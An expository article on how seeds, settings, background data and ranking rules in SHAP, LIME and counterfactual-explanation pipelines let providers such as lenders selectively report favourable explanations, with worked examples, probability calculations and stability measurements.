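# Hidden degrees of freedom in AI explanation pipelines and the selective reporting they allow

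## What an explanation pipeline is and where its choices lie

Banks, employers and universities use machine-learning models, programs fitted to records of past cases, to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a place. Such a model turns dozens or hundreds of facts about a person into a score, and usually nobody can tell from the model itself why it produced that score. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore built methods that run after the decision and briefly explain it. An explanation pipeline is everything that turns a model and an input into that explanation: the data, the training of the model, the explanation method, its settings, its random numbers and the rule for choosing what to report. Most of these parts could reasonably have been different, and changing one often changes the explanation of the same decision.

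Suppose a bank refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. The bank can run its explanation software once and send the result, or run it five hundred times with different settings and send the result it likes best. The bank is the provider of the explanation, the applicant is the recipient, and an outsider who checks the bank's work is an auditor.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) give an invented example in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. Bob, a lender, tells Alice that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more in income and two more years of work. His software also found that the model would have accepted her if she had identified as male. Both explanations are true of the model, but the second changes fewer features, which Bob claims to prefer. He sends the first because it hides the role of gender. Alice gets a raise, reapplies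 two years later and succeeds, with no reason to suspect anything.

Each of Bob's statements is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. The other common kind, feature attribution, gives every input feature (income, age, years in the job) a number for its contribution to the output. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) give an example of each for Mr Smith, who was refused a loan. The attribution is that his low income counted towards the refusal, and the counterfactual is that €10,000 more would have got him the loan. The two best-known attribution methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP treats some features as absent by replacing their values with those of a set of reference people (the background data), and records how the model's score changes. LIME makes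 many altered copies of the applicant's data, collects the model's score for each and fits a simple formula to the results. Counterfactual methods search among altered versions of the applicant's data for one that the model would accept.

### From data to report

The first choices are about the data, such as which features to include, how to handle missing values, and whether to enter age as a number or in ten-year bands. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites work by Hwang and colleagues in which banding, a seemingly routine step, substantially changed the importance that SHAP assigned, even with the trained model held fixed.

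The next step is training, which usually starts from random numbers and a handful of settings. Changing these can produce models that predict about equally well but rely on different features, and the bank needs only one of them.

Then the bank picks an explanation method. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same person, data and model. The model was a large collection of small decision trees trained on census records. One version of SHAP gave the first of twelve features a large share of the prediction, while DiCE put the most weight on the ninth.

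Every method has its own settings. A user of LIME chooses how many altered copies to make and how quickly a copy's weight falls as it differs more from the real applicant. A user of SHAP chooses the background data. Counterfactual methods need a measure of distance, so someone must decide how much change in one feature equals a given change in another. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a hypothetical lender whose scaling treats $5,000 of annual income as equal to a year in the job, and a competitor whose scaling, based on its training data, uses $10,000. The two could give the same applicant different advice. DiCE also lets the provider list the features that a counterfactual may change. If the provider leaves sex off the list, no counterfactual will reveal that sex mattered.

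The next choice after the settings is the seed, the number that starts a pseudo-random generator and so fixes all the random draws of a run. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and the common sampling version of SHAP draws random combinations of features. Rerunning either method on the same applicant with only the seed changed therefore gives different numbers.

The provider may now have several candidate explanations, and uses a ranking rule to choose between them. Bob's declared rule favoured the fewest changed features. He could equally well have declared a rule favouring the smallest total change, which can rank a different candidate first. Finally, the provider reports the explanation, perhaps with the name of the method, and perhaps with the code and the seed.

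Because these choices multiply, a bank with two ways of coding age, three equally accurate models, two explanation methods, five settings for each method and ten seeds has 600 combinations to try. Many will give similar explanations, but the bank needs only one that gives the explanation it wants to report.

A run is one execution of the pipeline with every choice fixed, and it produces one explanation. A degree of freedom is a choice in the pipeline that the provider could reasonably have made differently. It is hidden when the provider does not disclose the alternatives it tried. Selective reporting means choosing which runs to disclose after seeing their results. A bank that settles its method, seed and ranking rule before the applicant writes in, and then sends whatever explanation results, makes as many choices as Bob but does not report selectively.

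### Selection, fabrication and tampering

A bank that writes "your income was too low" with no computation behind it has fabricated an explanation, and an auditor could discover this by rerunning the software. Other providers might tamper with the training data, the model or the input. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) collects demonstrations in which researchers planted false records in training data, altered biased models to hide the bias from SHAP and LIME without removing it, and changed images too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the explanation.

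A provider who only selects which explanation to report still explains the model that made the decision, uses the method as its inventors intended, and reports real numbers. Goethals and colleagues concentrate on this case partly because the party that explains a decision may have no authority to alter the model. They write that the explanation it returns "will still be technically correct".

Retraining is a borderline case. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) describe an analyst who uses software to build many models, keeps those that predict well and publishes the one whose explanation suits the analyst. This changes the model, but each candidate is a genuine model that somebody might have reached innocently, so Sharma and colleagues call the practice "lying through omission".

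Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's prediction generally has no single true explanation. There is no mathematically unique way to divide a prediction among its input features, so each method relies on its own assumptions, and even an expert who took the model apart would not find a single internal reason. This makes selection harder to object to. The applicant can still complain that the bank looked at several defensible explanations and let its own interest decide among them, but not that it withheld the true one.

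### The precedent in statistics

Psychologists had met a version of this problem some years earlier. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions researchers make during a study, such as whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and what to control for. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. That limit applies to a single analysis, so a researcher who tries several and reports only the one that worked has had several chances to get a false positive.

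Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples in which no effect existed. Choosing freely between two outcome measures or their average raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. The rate was 7.7% when researchers added ten observations per condition whenever the first test was not significant, 11.7% when they could choose whether to control for gender, and 12.6% when they could drop one of three conditions. Combining all four raised it to 61%. Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or another tune. When the analysis controlled for their fathers' ages, the students who had heard the Beatles song appeared to be nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference. Simmons and colleagues stress that they used legitimate statistics and reported the studies truthfully.

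The practice later became known as p-hacking, after the p-value that researchers were trying to push below 0.05. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that everyone thought it was wrong "the way it is wrong to jaywalk", and that many researchers, themselves included, readily admitted to it.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, and Eric Loken, of the human development department at Penn State, worried that the word suggested cheating. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) describe a researcher who runs only one test but settles its details after looking at the data. They write the result as T(*y*; φ(*y*)), where *y* is the data and φ stands for all the choices of coding, exclusion and comparison, which depend on *y*. Suppose the theory is that Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its questions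 concern health care or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological; if it appears only among women, she can explain that women are more sensitive to context. Either test would have seemed the natural one to run. She can truthfully say that she ran just one test, but its false-positive rate is no longer guaranteed to be 5%. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices* (2018), Gelman added that decisions about preparing the data create forks just as decisions about analysing them do.

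For example, an analyst at a bank might run SHAP and find the applicant's postcode ranked first. That looks odd to her, so she checks the background data, finds that it is three years old, and replaces it with data on recent applicants. Income now ranks first, which looks right, so she stops. Each step is sensible, but she would never have checked the age of the background data if income had ranked first to begin with. She has reported selectively without realizing it.

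The parallel with p-hacking is limited. A hypothesis such as "this song makes people younger" is either true or false, so one can count how often a procedure gives the wrong answer. If Bordt and colleagues are right that a complicated model has no unique true explanation, one can't count false explanations in the same way, and the harm has to lie in what the recipient wrongly infers from the explanation she receives.

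### Who gains from the choice

Barocas and colleagues brought the term "degrees of freedom" to explanations. Their starting point is that the provider of an explanation must choose what to leave out, because listing every feature would overwhelm the applicant and might reveal the model. They point to the notices that US credit law has long required lenders to send to refused applicants. These notices must give the actual principal reasons for the refusal, in practice no more than four. The law does not define what makes a reason principal. Official commentary suggests comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average among either people who only just passed or all applicants.

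The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 10 for length of employment. If those who just passed average 32 and 18, her larger shortfall against them is in income (12 points versus 8). If all applicants average 34 and 30, her larger shortfall against them is in length of employment (20 points versus 14). A lender may use either comparison, though Barocas and colleagues note that it is unclear whether firms use these methods. Counterfactual explanations also involve choices. Lenders offer loans at various interest rates, so an explanation of how to qualify has to assume a rate, and a lender could pick the one that earns it the most.

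According to Bordt and colleagues, whether such latitude does harm depends on whether the provider and recipient of an explanation share the same interests. They do in a cooperative setting, such as when engineers debug their own model or a company builds a skin-cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. Different explanations then offer different useful views of the model. A refused loan is an adversarial setting, because the applicant may want to contest the decision and the bank would prefer that it couldn't be contested. A provider that deals with the same recipient repeatedly might stay honest because a bad explanation would lose it trust, but a one-time exchange gives it no such incentive.

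Goethals and colleagues describe three ways a provider in that position can exploit the choice. It can switch to another explanation technique, though recipients may notice if one gets a bar chart and the next a sentence. It can change the settings or the implementation. It can also exploit randomness by rerunning the same software until a convenient answer appears. To show the range of options, they compare the output of several counterfactual algorithms for one refused applicant in an Australian credit data set. SEDC changed only the bank account feature, and DiCE changed only the applicant's other investments. A variant of NICE changed four features, and WIT changed all fourteen, including sex.

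The motives that Goethals and colleagues describe concern liability, belief and profit. A bank may want to hide discrimination, or a carmaker to blame a crash on the driver. A group that favours stricter immigration rules could take a model that predicts how well immigrants integrate and publicise the weight it gives to language skills but not the weight it gives to government support. An employer could give older candidates advice that they cannot act on. A recruitment site could tell a rejected applicant that her CV lacked Python, next to an advertisement for a Python course. Goethals and colleagues accept that some providers would select explanations for good reasons, such as to avoid repeating a stereotype, but doubt that an unregulated company should make that decision.

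Hinns and colleagues explain why disclosing the procedure settles only part of the matter. A provider can publish its code and seed, and an auditor can rerun the code and get exactly the same explanation, but the provider may still have tried other seeds, settings, starting points or computing budgets without reporting them. They call these choices the pipeline's "hidden degrees of freedom".

### How common it is

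Nobody knows how often providers report explanations selectively. Sharma and colleagues, who showed how easily software can carry out the search, present no case of it "in the wild" and argue only that the means, motive and opportunity exist. Bob is fictional, and the banks and carmakers in Goethals and colleagues are hypothetical. Opportunity has the firmest support of the three, since anyone can run the software and watch the explanations change. The motive is plausible but inferred from incentives.

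Goethals and colleagues cite research by Krishna and co-workers in which most developers, faced with explanations that disagreed, chose between them by arbitrary rules of thumb such as personal preference. This is selection after the fact, even if nobody meant to deceive. According to Financial Services Perspectives' *CFPB examinations highlight fair lending risks in credit scoring models* (2025), examiners from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found that some lenders using credit scoring models had not done enough to ensure that their refusal notices complied with the law. The examiners told them to test the methods they used to identify the principal reasons for refusal. This is evidence of weak checking, but it does not show that any lender had searched for a convenient reason.

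The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because selective reporting leaves little evidence. The recipient gets one explanation and no list of the runs behind it. Published psychology papers also contained few signs of selective reporting, and much of the evidence came from asking researchers about their methods. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to using interim results to decide when to stop collecting data. A similar survey of the people who run explanation software for banks and employers would be a better way to find out how common selective reporting is than waiting for a scandal.

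## How picking one run from many changes what a report means

Counting cases of selective reporting requires first deciding what qualifies as one. Hinns and colleagues formally define selective reporting for counterfactual explanations, and call it cherry-picking. Roughly, a provider has cherry-picked if it could have sent an explanation that ranked higher by the provider's own rule.

### A definition by rank

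The definition starts with an applicant *x*, a set *F* of trained models that the provider considers and a set *A* of explanation methods that it considers. Each method *a*, applied to a model *f*, gives one explanation for the applicant, written *a*(*f*, *x*). Together these make up the admissible explanation space:

*E*(*x*) = { *a*(*f*, *x*) : *f* ∈ *F*, *a* ∈ *A* }

A bank with three models and ten methods has at most 30 explanations in this space, and fewer if some of them coincide.

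A utility function *u* then scores every explanation, and higher scores are better. Scores can tie, so the provider also needs a tie-breaking rule, such as preferring the explanation its software found first, to put the explanations in a strict order. An explanation *e* counts as cherry-picked if it is not ranked first (rank(*e*) > 1). Hinns and colleagues call the complete procedure (data, models, methods and ranking rule) the specification. They accept that any tie-break is arbitrary, but take frequent ties as a sign that the utility is too coarse to be sound.

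In their worked example, a model rejects a loan application from a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The admissible space contains five explanations, each describing a version of her that the model would accept.

| Explanation | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by features changed | Distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
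| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

The first utility is sparsity, which prefers explanations that change fewer features. Explanation 1 changes only income and gender, so it comes first. Explanations 2, 3 and 4 each change three features, and the tie-break puts them in order of their numbers. A lender that would rather not mention gender could send explanation 2 or 3, and would then have cherry-picked. (Hinns and colleagues at first have the lender choose explanation 4 for this purpose, evidently a slip, since that one changes gender too.)

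### Choosing the rule afterwards

Suppose an auditor now asks the lender which rule it used. The lender has all five explanations in front of it and can look for a respectable rule that puts a suitable one first. Distance will do. The lender rescales income and age so that the lowest value among the applicant and the five explanations becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An extra €1,000 then counts as 0.1 and an extra year of age as 0.2, while a change of gender or of job type counts as 1. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

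- Explanation 1: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044
- Explanation 3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

Explanation 3 is now the closest to the applicant, and the lender can tell her that she would have got the loan if she had €1,000 more and a permanent job, and were a year older. An auditor who recomputes the distances will also find that explanation 3 is the closest.

Hinns and colleagues call this omittance. The lender leaves the rule it really used out of the stated specification and substitutes one it picked after seeing the results. The substitution is hard to fault because distance is a standard criterion and, in this example, has the advantage of producing no ties.

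The lender has more freedom to choose the result than the example shows, because explanation 3 wins by only 0.019 and that margin depends on the scaling. If the lender had taken its scales from a customer base with incomes spanning €200,000 and ages spanning 50 years, explanation 1 would have been closer, but explanation 3 would still have won if the incomes had spanned €100,000. The losing candidates also help set the scale. Without explanations 2 and 5, the ages in the table run only from 30 to 32, so one year counts as 0.5 and explanation 1 comes first. A lender could therefore get the order it wants by keeping or dropping explanations it never meant to send.

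The lender could also keep the sparsity rule and omit a run. If it doesn't disclose the run that produced explanation 1, the three explanations with three changes tie for first place, and the tie-break selects explanation 2, which doesn't change gender. If the tie-break selects whichever explanation was found first, running the methods in a different order would lead to explanation 3 instead.

### Whether an honest lender cherry-picks

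The definition works well for this lender but less well for honest ones. It requires each method to give a single explanation *a*(*f*, *x*), so Hinns and colleagues treat each seed of a random method as a separate method.

A lender might choose seed 7 before anyone applies, run its software once and send the applicant the result. Any seed from 1 to 10 would have been equally reasonable, and for this applicant the ten seeds give ten different explanations. Seed 7 has a one-in-ten chance of giving the top-ranked explanation, so under the definition there is a nine-in-ten chance that the lender has cherry-picked, even though it never saw the alternatives.

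One could reply that *A* contains only the methods the provider considered, and that this lender considered only seed 7, so its single explanation ranks first out of one. This seems the better reading, but it makes the verdict depend on which runs the lender carried out, which nobody can work out from the ranking. It also doesn't help an outsider. If a provider shares its model's code without the seed, Hinns and colleagues have the auditor treat every possible seed as admissible, and an auditor who did this would usually find against the honest lender.

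The utility raises a similar problem. At one point Hinns and colleagues describe the true utility as the one that the provider "actually optimised for". But if a lender optimises for explanations that don't mention gender, the explanation it sends ranks first by that utility, so the lender has not cherry-picked. They avoid this result by assuming that the specification is sound and that the provider fixed it independently of the outcome. Their definition therefore depends heavily on an assumption about when and why the lender chose its rule.

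Medical researchers define selective reporting by how results are chosen for a report. Dwan, Williamson and colleagues (2013) write in *Guidance to detect, evaluate and prevent the problem of selective reporting* that the bias occurs when the inclusion of outcomes or analyses "is based on the results". *Causes of reporting bias* (2019) similarly defines it as a decision to report that depends on the direction or magnitude of the findings. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, tells its reviewers to look for results that a trial's authors selected from several they had calculated. Typically, a trial measures pain on several scales and reports only the scale with the most favourable result. Reviewers try to find the analysis plan and check whether it was completed before the trial's authors could see the outcomes, so they don't have to decide which pain scale is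 best. Dwan and colleagues reviewed twenty studies and found that the odds of full reporting were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for statistically significant outcomes as for others.

Selective reporting of explanations can also be defined by process, as reporting that depends on the results of other runs. By this definition, Bob and the bank analyst who replaced her background data reported selectively. The lender with seed 7 did not, because it would have sent the same explanation whatever the other nine seeds gave.

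This definition also covers some harmless conduct. A lender might announce in advance that it runs ten seeds and sends the explanation with the fewest changes. The results of the other nine runs then affect what it sends, but the applicant knows this and can allow for it. The conduct is objectionable when the report doesn't disclose this dependence. The definition by rank has one practical advantage over the definition by process, because anyone with the full specification can check it by computation. Applying the definition by process requires knowing what the provider saw and when, which outsiders rarely know.

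### How many runs it takes

Suppose that a share *p* of all runs gives an explanation the provider would be happy to send, such as one that leaves out gender. One run fails to give such an explanation with probability 1 − *p*, and *K* independent runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

| Share of favourable runs | Chance of at least one in 10 runs | Chance of at least one in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
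|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

The last column is close to 3 divided by *p*. If a run takes ten seconds, a lender can do 59 runs in ten minutes. It will often need fewer because it can stop at the first success, which takes 20 runs on average when *p* is 5%.

The formula requires independent runs, and repeated runs of one random method on one applicant meet this condition if only the seed changes. However, the share *p* can vary between applicants, and an average over all of them would then mislead. Say that 10% of runs leave out gender for half of a lender's applicants, and that no runs do for the other half. The average share is 5%, but 59 runs per applicant will produce an explanation that leaves out gender for only about half of them. If a method gives the same answer for every seed, the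 lender has to change something else to get a different explanation.

The provider often wants a number to be as high or as low as possible. The more random draws there are to choose from, the further the best one tends to lie from the average. If Φ(*z*) is the chance that a single draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies below a value *z*, the chance that *K* independent draws all do is Φ(*z*)^*K*. The average of the largest draw has no simple general formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it. It lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred, so the first ten runs provide most of the gain from a hundred.

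For example, suppose SHAP gives gender a weight that averages 0.10 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A lender that wants this weight to look small can expect about 0.07 from the lowest of ten runs and 0.05 from the lowest of a hundred. If postcode has a weight of 0.06 in every run, reporting the lowest of a hundred would typically make gender seem to matter less than postcode, even though its average weight is higher.

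One large experiment fits the calculation well, although real scores need not follow a bell curve. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured how much a model's score improves across 1,965 data sets when a researcher reports the best seed instead of the average over seeds. The score was AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a model that ranks every positive case above every negative one. For random forests, which combine many randomly varied decision trees, the average gain was 0.012 with 5 seeds, 0.016 with 10, 0.021 with 25, 0.024 with 50 and 0.026 with 100. Dividing each gain by the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws gives between 0.0103 and 0.0107, as expected if the scores were normal with a typical standard deviation of about 0.01. Logistic regression gained nothing because its training gives the same result for every seed.

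These accuracy scores confirm how the gain grows with the number of runs, but not how large it is for explanations. The size of the gain depends on how much the explanations vary. In another of Roth's experiments, choosing the best of ten seeds added 0.137 to the AUC when the data set had 50 records and 0.005 when it had 10,000.

Runs with different settings usually share something, such as the trained model, which limits how much a provider can gain by choosing among them. Biau (2026) shows in *The Random Analyst* that if every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the expected gain is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent runs, because selection cannot exploit the component that all runs share. At a correlation of 0.75, the best of a hundred runs lies on average only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for independent runs.

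Biau also considers pipelines built from a series of yes-or-no choices, each of which pushes the result up or down a little. Ten such choices make 1,024 pipelines, but many are nearly the same, so the expected best result is √(20/π), or 2.52, standard deviations above the mean. That is about the same as the expected best of a hundred independent runs. So a count of combinations, like the 600 available to the bank with two ways of coding age, overstates how much selection can improve the result when the combinations resemble each other.

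A provider can also shift the result without looking at it or intending to hide anything. In another of Biau's models, the analyst picks the run with the best score on some other measure. The reported number then shifts by the amount it would if the analyst had selected on it directly, multiplied by the correlation between the two. For example, a lender might choose the best of a hundred runs by a quality score that correlates at 0.3 with a low weight on gender. The weight it reports would then be about 0.75 standard deviations too low on average.

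### Reproducible but not representative

Suppose the lender tries 59 seeds, finds that seed 37 produces an explanation that leaves out gender, and sends that explanation. It then publishes its code with the seed set to 37, and an auditor who reruns the code gets the same explanation.

Any of the other 58 runs, including the many that mention gender, would have passed the same test if the lender had published that run's seed. The published code is also identical to that of a lender that chose seed 37 in advance and ran it once. The definition by rank does not help the auditor here, because the stated specification now contains one model, one method and one seed. The admissible space therefore has only one explanation, which must rank first. Hinns and colleagues point out that this explanation still need not be "representative of all runs that were performed".

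Selection changes what the applicant can conclude from an explanation. Suppose 95% of runs mention gender if the model relies on it, and 5% do if it doesn't. She thinks the two equally likely and receives an explanation that leaves gender out. If the lender ran its software once, this result was 19 times as likely from a model that doesn't rely on gender, so she can be 95% confident that hers doesn't. But if the lender was ready to run it up to 59 times and send any explanation that left gender out, it had a 95% chance of finding one even if the model relied on gender, and was practically certain to find one otherwise. She should then be only 51% confident, barely more than the 50% she started with. The letter she receives is the same in both cases, and we can see that she has lost information in the second without deciding which explanation is true.

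A fresh seed that the lender did not choose would be more informative than a rerun of seed 37. If the model relies on gender, the new run has only a 5% chance of leaving it out again. Biau proves a similar result for statistical estimates. If every candidate analysis would find the right answer when chosen in advance, checking the selected one on new, independent data removes the distortion that the search caused. This protection weakens if the analyst can keep looking at the new data and choosing again. A fresh seed can expose selection among seeds, but not a decision to bar the software from changing gender.

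Asking the lender to repeat its whole search does not help either. Biau simulates an analyst who has 2,981 independent estimates of a quantity whose true value is 0 and reports the largest. A single estimate chosen in advance has a standard deviation of 0.100 around 0. The reported maximum averages 0.354, with a standard deviation of only 0.033. Repeated searches therefore agree with one another about three times as closely as single estimates chosen in advance, even though their results are all far from 0. The chance that two searches pick the same candidate is 1 in 2,981. A lender that searched thousands of seeds twice could likewise get nearly the same low weight for gender from two different seeds and present the agreement as proof that its explanation is stable.

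## Random seeds and sampling budgets in SHAP and LIME

A lender gains by trying many seeds only if the explanation changes from seed to seed. SHAP and LIME explanations often do, because both methods estimate feature scores from random samples. Smaller samples make the scores vary more.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a joint profit among the players who earned it. In SHAP, the players are the features, and any set of features *S* is a coalition. To compute the coalition's value *v*(*S*), the software keeps the applicant's values for the features in *S*, fills in the others from each row of the background data, and averages the model's predictions.

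Suppose a model predicts an applicant's risk of default from income and savings alone. Its average prediction over the background data is 50%. The prediction becomes 70% with her income filled in, 60% with her savings, and 90% with both. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after savings, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. Savings adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after income, so its Shapley value is 15. The two values add up to the 40 points between 50% and 90%.

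With *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is its average effect over every order in which one could add the features:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions *S* that leave out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The first bracket is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP and proved that only these values meet three conditions. The attributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition.

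The model, the applicant and the background data together determine a single correct set of Shapley values, but computing it exactly can take a great many predictions. Each of the 2^*d* coalitions of *d* features needs one prediction per background row, and there are 1,024 coalitions for ten features, 65,536 for sixteen and over a billion for thirty. A lender with ten features that used its 36,000 training records as background data would need about 37 million predictions to explain one refusal.

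### Where the random draws come in

SHAP software saves computation by averaging over a sample of background rows, often 100, instead of all the training data. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* that the error of this average shrinks only with the square root of the number of rows, so it takes about 100 rows to get within 10% and 10,000 to get within 1%.

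The software can also sample the coalitions. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted linear regression that predicts *v*(*S*) from which features are in *S*. Their method, Kernel SHAP, fits this regression to some of the coalitions. As Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, describe it, the software draws coalitions with probability proportional to their regression weight:

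(*d* − 1) / [ C(*d*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*d* − |*S*|) ]

C(*d*, |*S*|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Changing the seed changes which coalitions are sampled, which slightly changes the coefficients. This source of randomness disappears if the software evaluates every coalition, as *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes. Faster exact methods exist for some models, including decision trees and linear models.

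LIME instead draws artificial data points at random. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) describe the steps for a table of numerical data in *Green LIME*. The software draws perhaps 5,000 artificial applicants from a bell curve centred on the real one, with the spread of each feature taken from the training data. It then fits a straight-line formula to the model's predictions for these applicants, giving the most weight to those nearest the real one. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they change with the seed because the artificial applicants do. Stadler and colleagues warn that with a small sample or a narrow neighbourhood, a feature can count for the applicant in one run and against her in the next.

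For images, LIME divides the picture into regions and makes altered copies, each with a random selection of regions hidden. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, show LIME explanations of why an image classifier identified a matchstick in a photograph. The highlighted regions changed when only the random seed was different.

### Five explanations of the same prediction

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations differ across repeated runs on the same query. They use "explanation multiplicity" for substantively different explanations that one method produces in this way. They used one seed for training the model and another for drawing the background rows, and changed one while holding the other fixed.

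They used four data sets: German Credit (988 loan applicants and 16 features), Diabetes (392 patients and 8 features), ACS Income (45,960 people in Virginia and 8 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 borrowers and 10 features). On each they trained five kinds of model, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. For each seed they ran SHAP five times per person, keeping the model fixed and drawing a new sample of 100 background rows for each run, the sample size common in SHAP's official tutorials. Five runs give ten pairs of explanations to compare for each person.

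Hwang and colleagues compared the two explanations in a pair in three main ways:

- Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the attributions.
- Top-3 Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of features in both top threes divided by the number in either. It is 0 if the top threes have the same members, 0.5 if one member differs, 0.8 if two do and 1 if all three do.
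- Rank-biased overlap, which compares the full rankings and gives more weight to agreement near the top.

To judge whether a distance was large, they built random baselines. For Euclidean distance, they used a Dirichlet distribution to model dividing a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, with most of it going to a few features, and calculated the typical distance between two such divisions. For rankings, they used a Mallows model, which randomly swaps items in a shared order, with larger departures from that order less likely. They varied the parameters of each model and used the lowest resulting baseline as the threshold.

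When only the background rows changed, the top-3 distance for FT-Transformer exceeded its threshold in 24% of comparisons on ACS Income, 28% on German Credit, 30% on Diabetes and 49% on Give Me Some Credit. These were the highest figures among the five kinds of model. The share of the same comparisons that exceeded the Euclidean threshold rounded to 0%. The leading feature differed between the two runs in 42.9% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit, compared with 4.4% on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes.

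Applicant 187 in the German Credit data is an extreme example of this variation. The model gave this applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk. One run named credit amount, existing credits and loan duration as the top three features, while another named savings, checking account and credit history. Existing credits ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th across runs. A lender could therefore choose between two letters giving entirely different reasons, both produced with the same model and method. The median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

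Hwang and colleagues caution that they can't attribute all of this variation to the background rows. Kernel SHAP has a setting meant to control its random draws of coalitions, but the setting had no effect when the software sampled coalitions instead of evaluating them all. They also haven't verified that they controlled the random draws in Permutation SHAP, another version they tested. For Kernel SHAP, this mainly affects German Credit, where the budget of 1,024 covers less than 2% of the coalitions. Even with all the training data as background, 9–13% of comparisons on that data set exceeded the top-3 threshold for the two neural networks. Kernel SHAP evaluated every coalition on the other three data sets, so the choice of rows probably caused the variation there.

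### Choosing a measure of stability

Whether explanations appear stable across seeds depends on how the provider measures stability, which matters because a provider accused of picking a lucky seed might answer that its explanations are stable. Suppose the third and fourth features have weights of 0.030 and 0.029 in one run, and the weights are swapped in the next. The Euclidean distance between the two explanations is only 0.0014, but the applicant now reads a different third reason for her refusal.

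The thresholds increase the contrast. By Hwang and colleagues' formula, the lowest Euclidean baseline for Give Me Some Credit is about 0.125. Explanations from 100 random rows lay on average only 0.006 to 0.010 from the explanation based on all the training data, so they had almost no chance of exceeding it. The top-3 threshold is stricter. For German Credit it is 0.298, and the smallest possible change scores 0.5, so any change exceeds it. The 24–49% is therefore best read as how often the membership of the top three changed, and the 0% as a sign that the values moved little relative to a rather lenient threshold.

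The provider can also choose how many features to compare. For FT-Transformer on German Credit, the share of comparisons over the threshold was 14% for the top two features, 26% for the top three, 36% for the top four and 46% for the top five, averaged over four ways of choosing the background. But a longer list can also look more stable. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, ran LIME 20 times on one case in a breast cancer data set. Pairs of runs agreed on the leading feature only 61% of the time but always agreed on which features made up the top two and the top three. A hospital could truthfully report perfect agreement on the top three, even though the leading feature depended on the seed.

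Measured stability also depends on which parts of the pipeline vary between runs. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran SHAP and LIME 50 times on each of 50 cases from four data sets. On two of the data sets, including one on diabetes, SHAP's attributions were practically identical in every run. Results this close imply that the background data stayed the same, whereas Hwang and colleagues drew new background rows for each run. A provider that reruns SHAP with fixed background rows can report near-perfect stability without revealing that other rows would have given different attributions.

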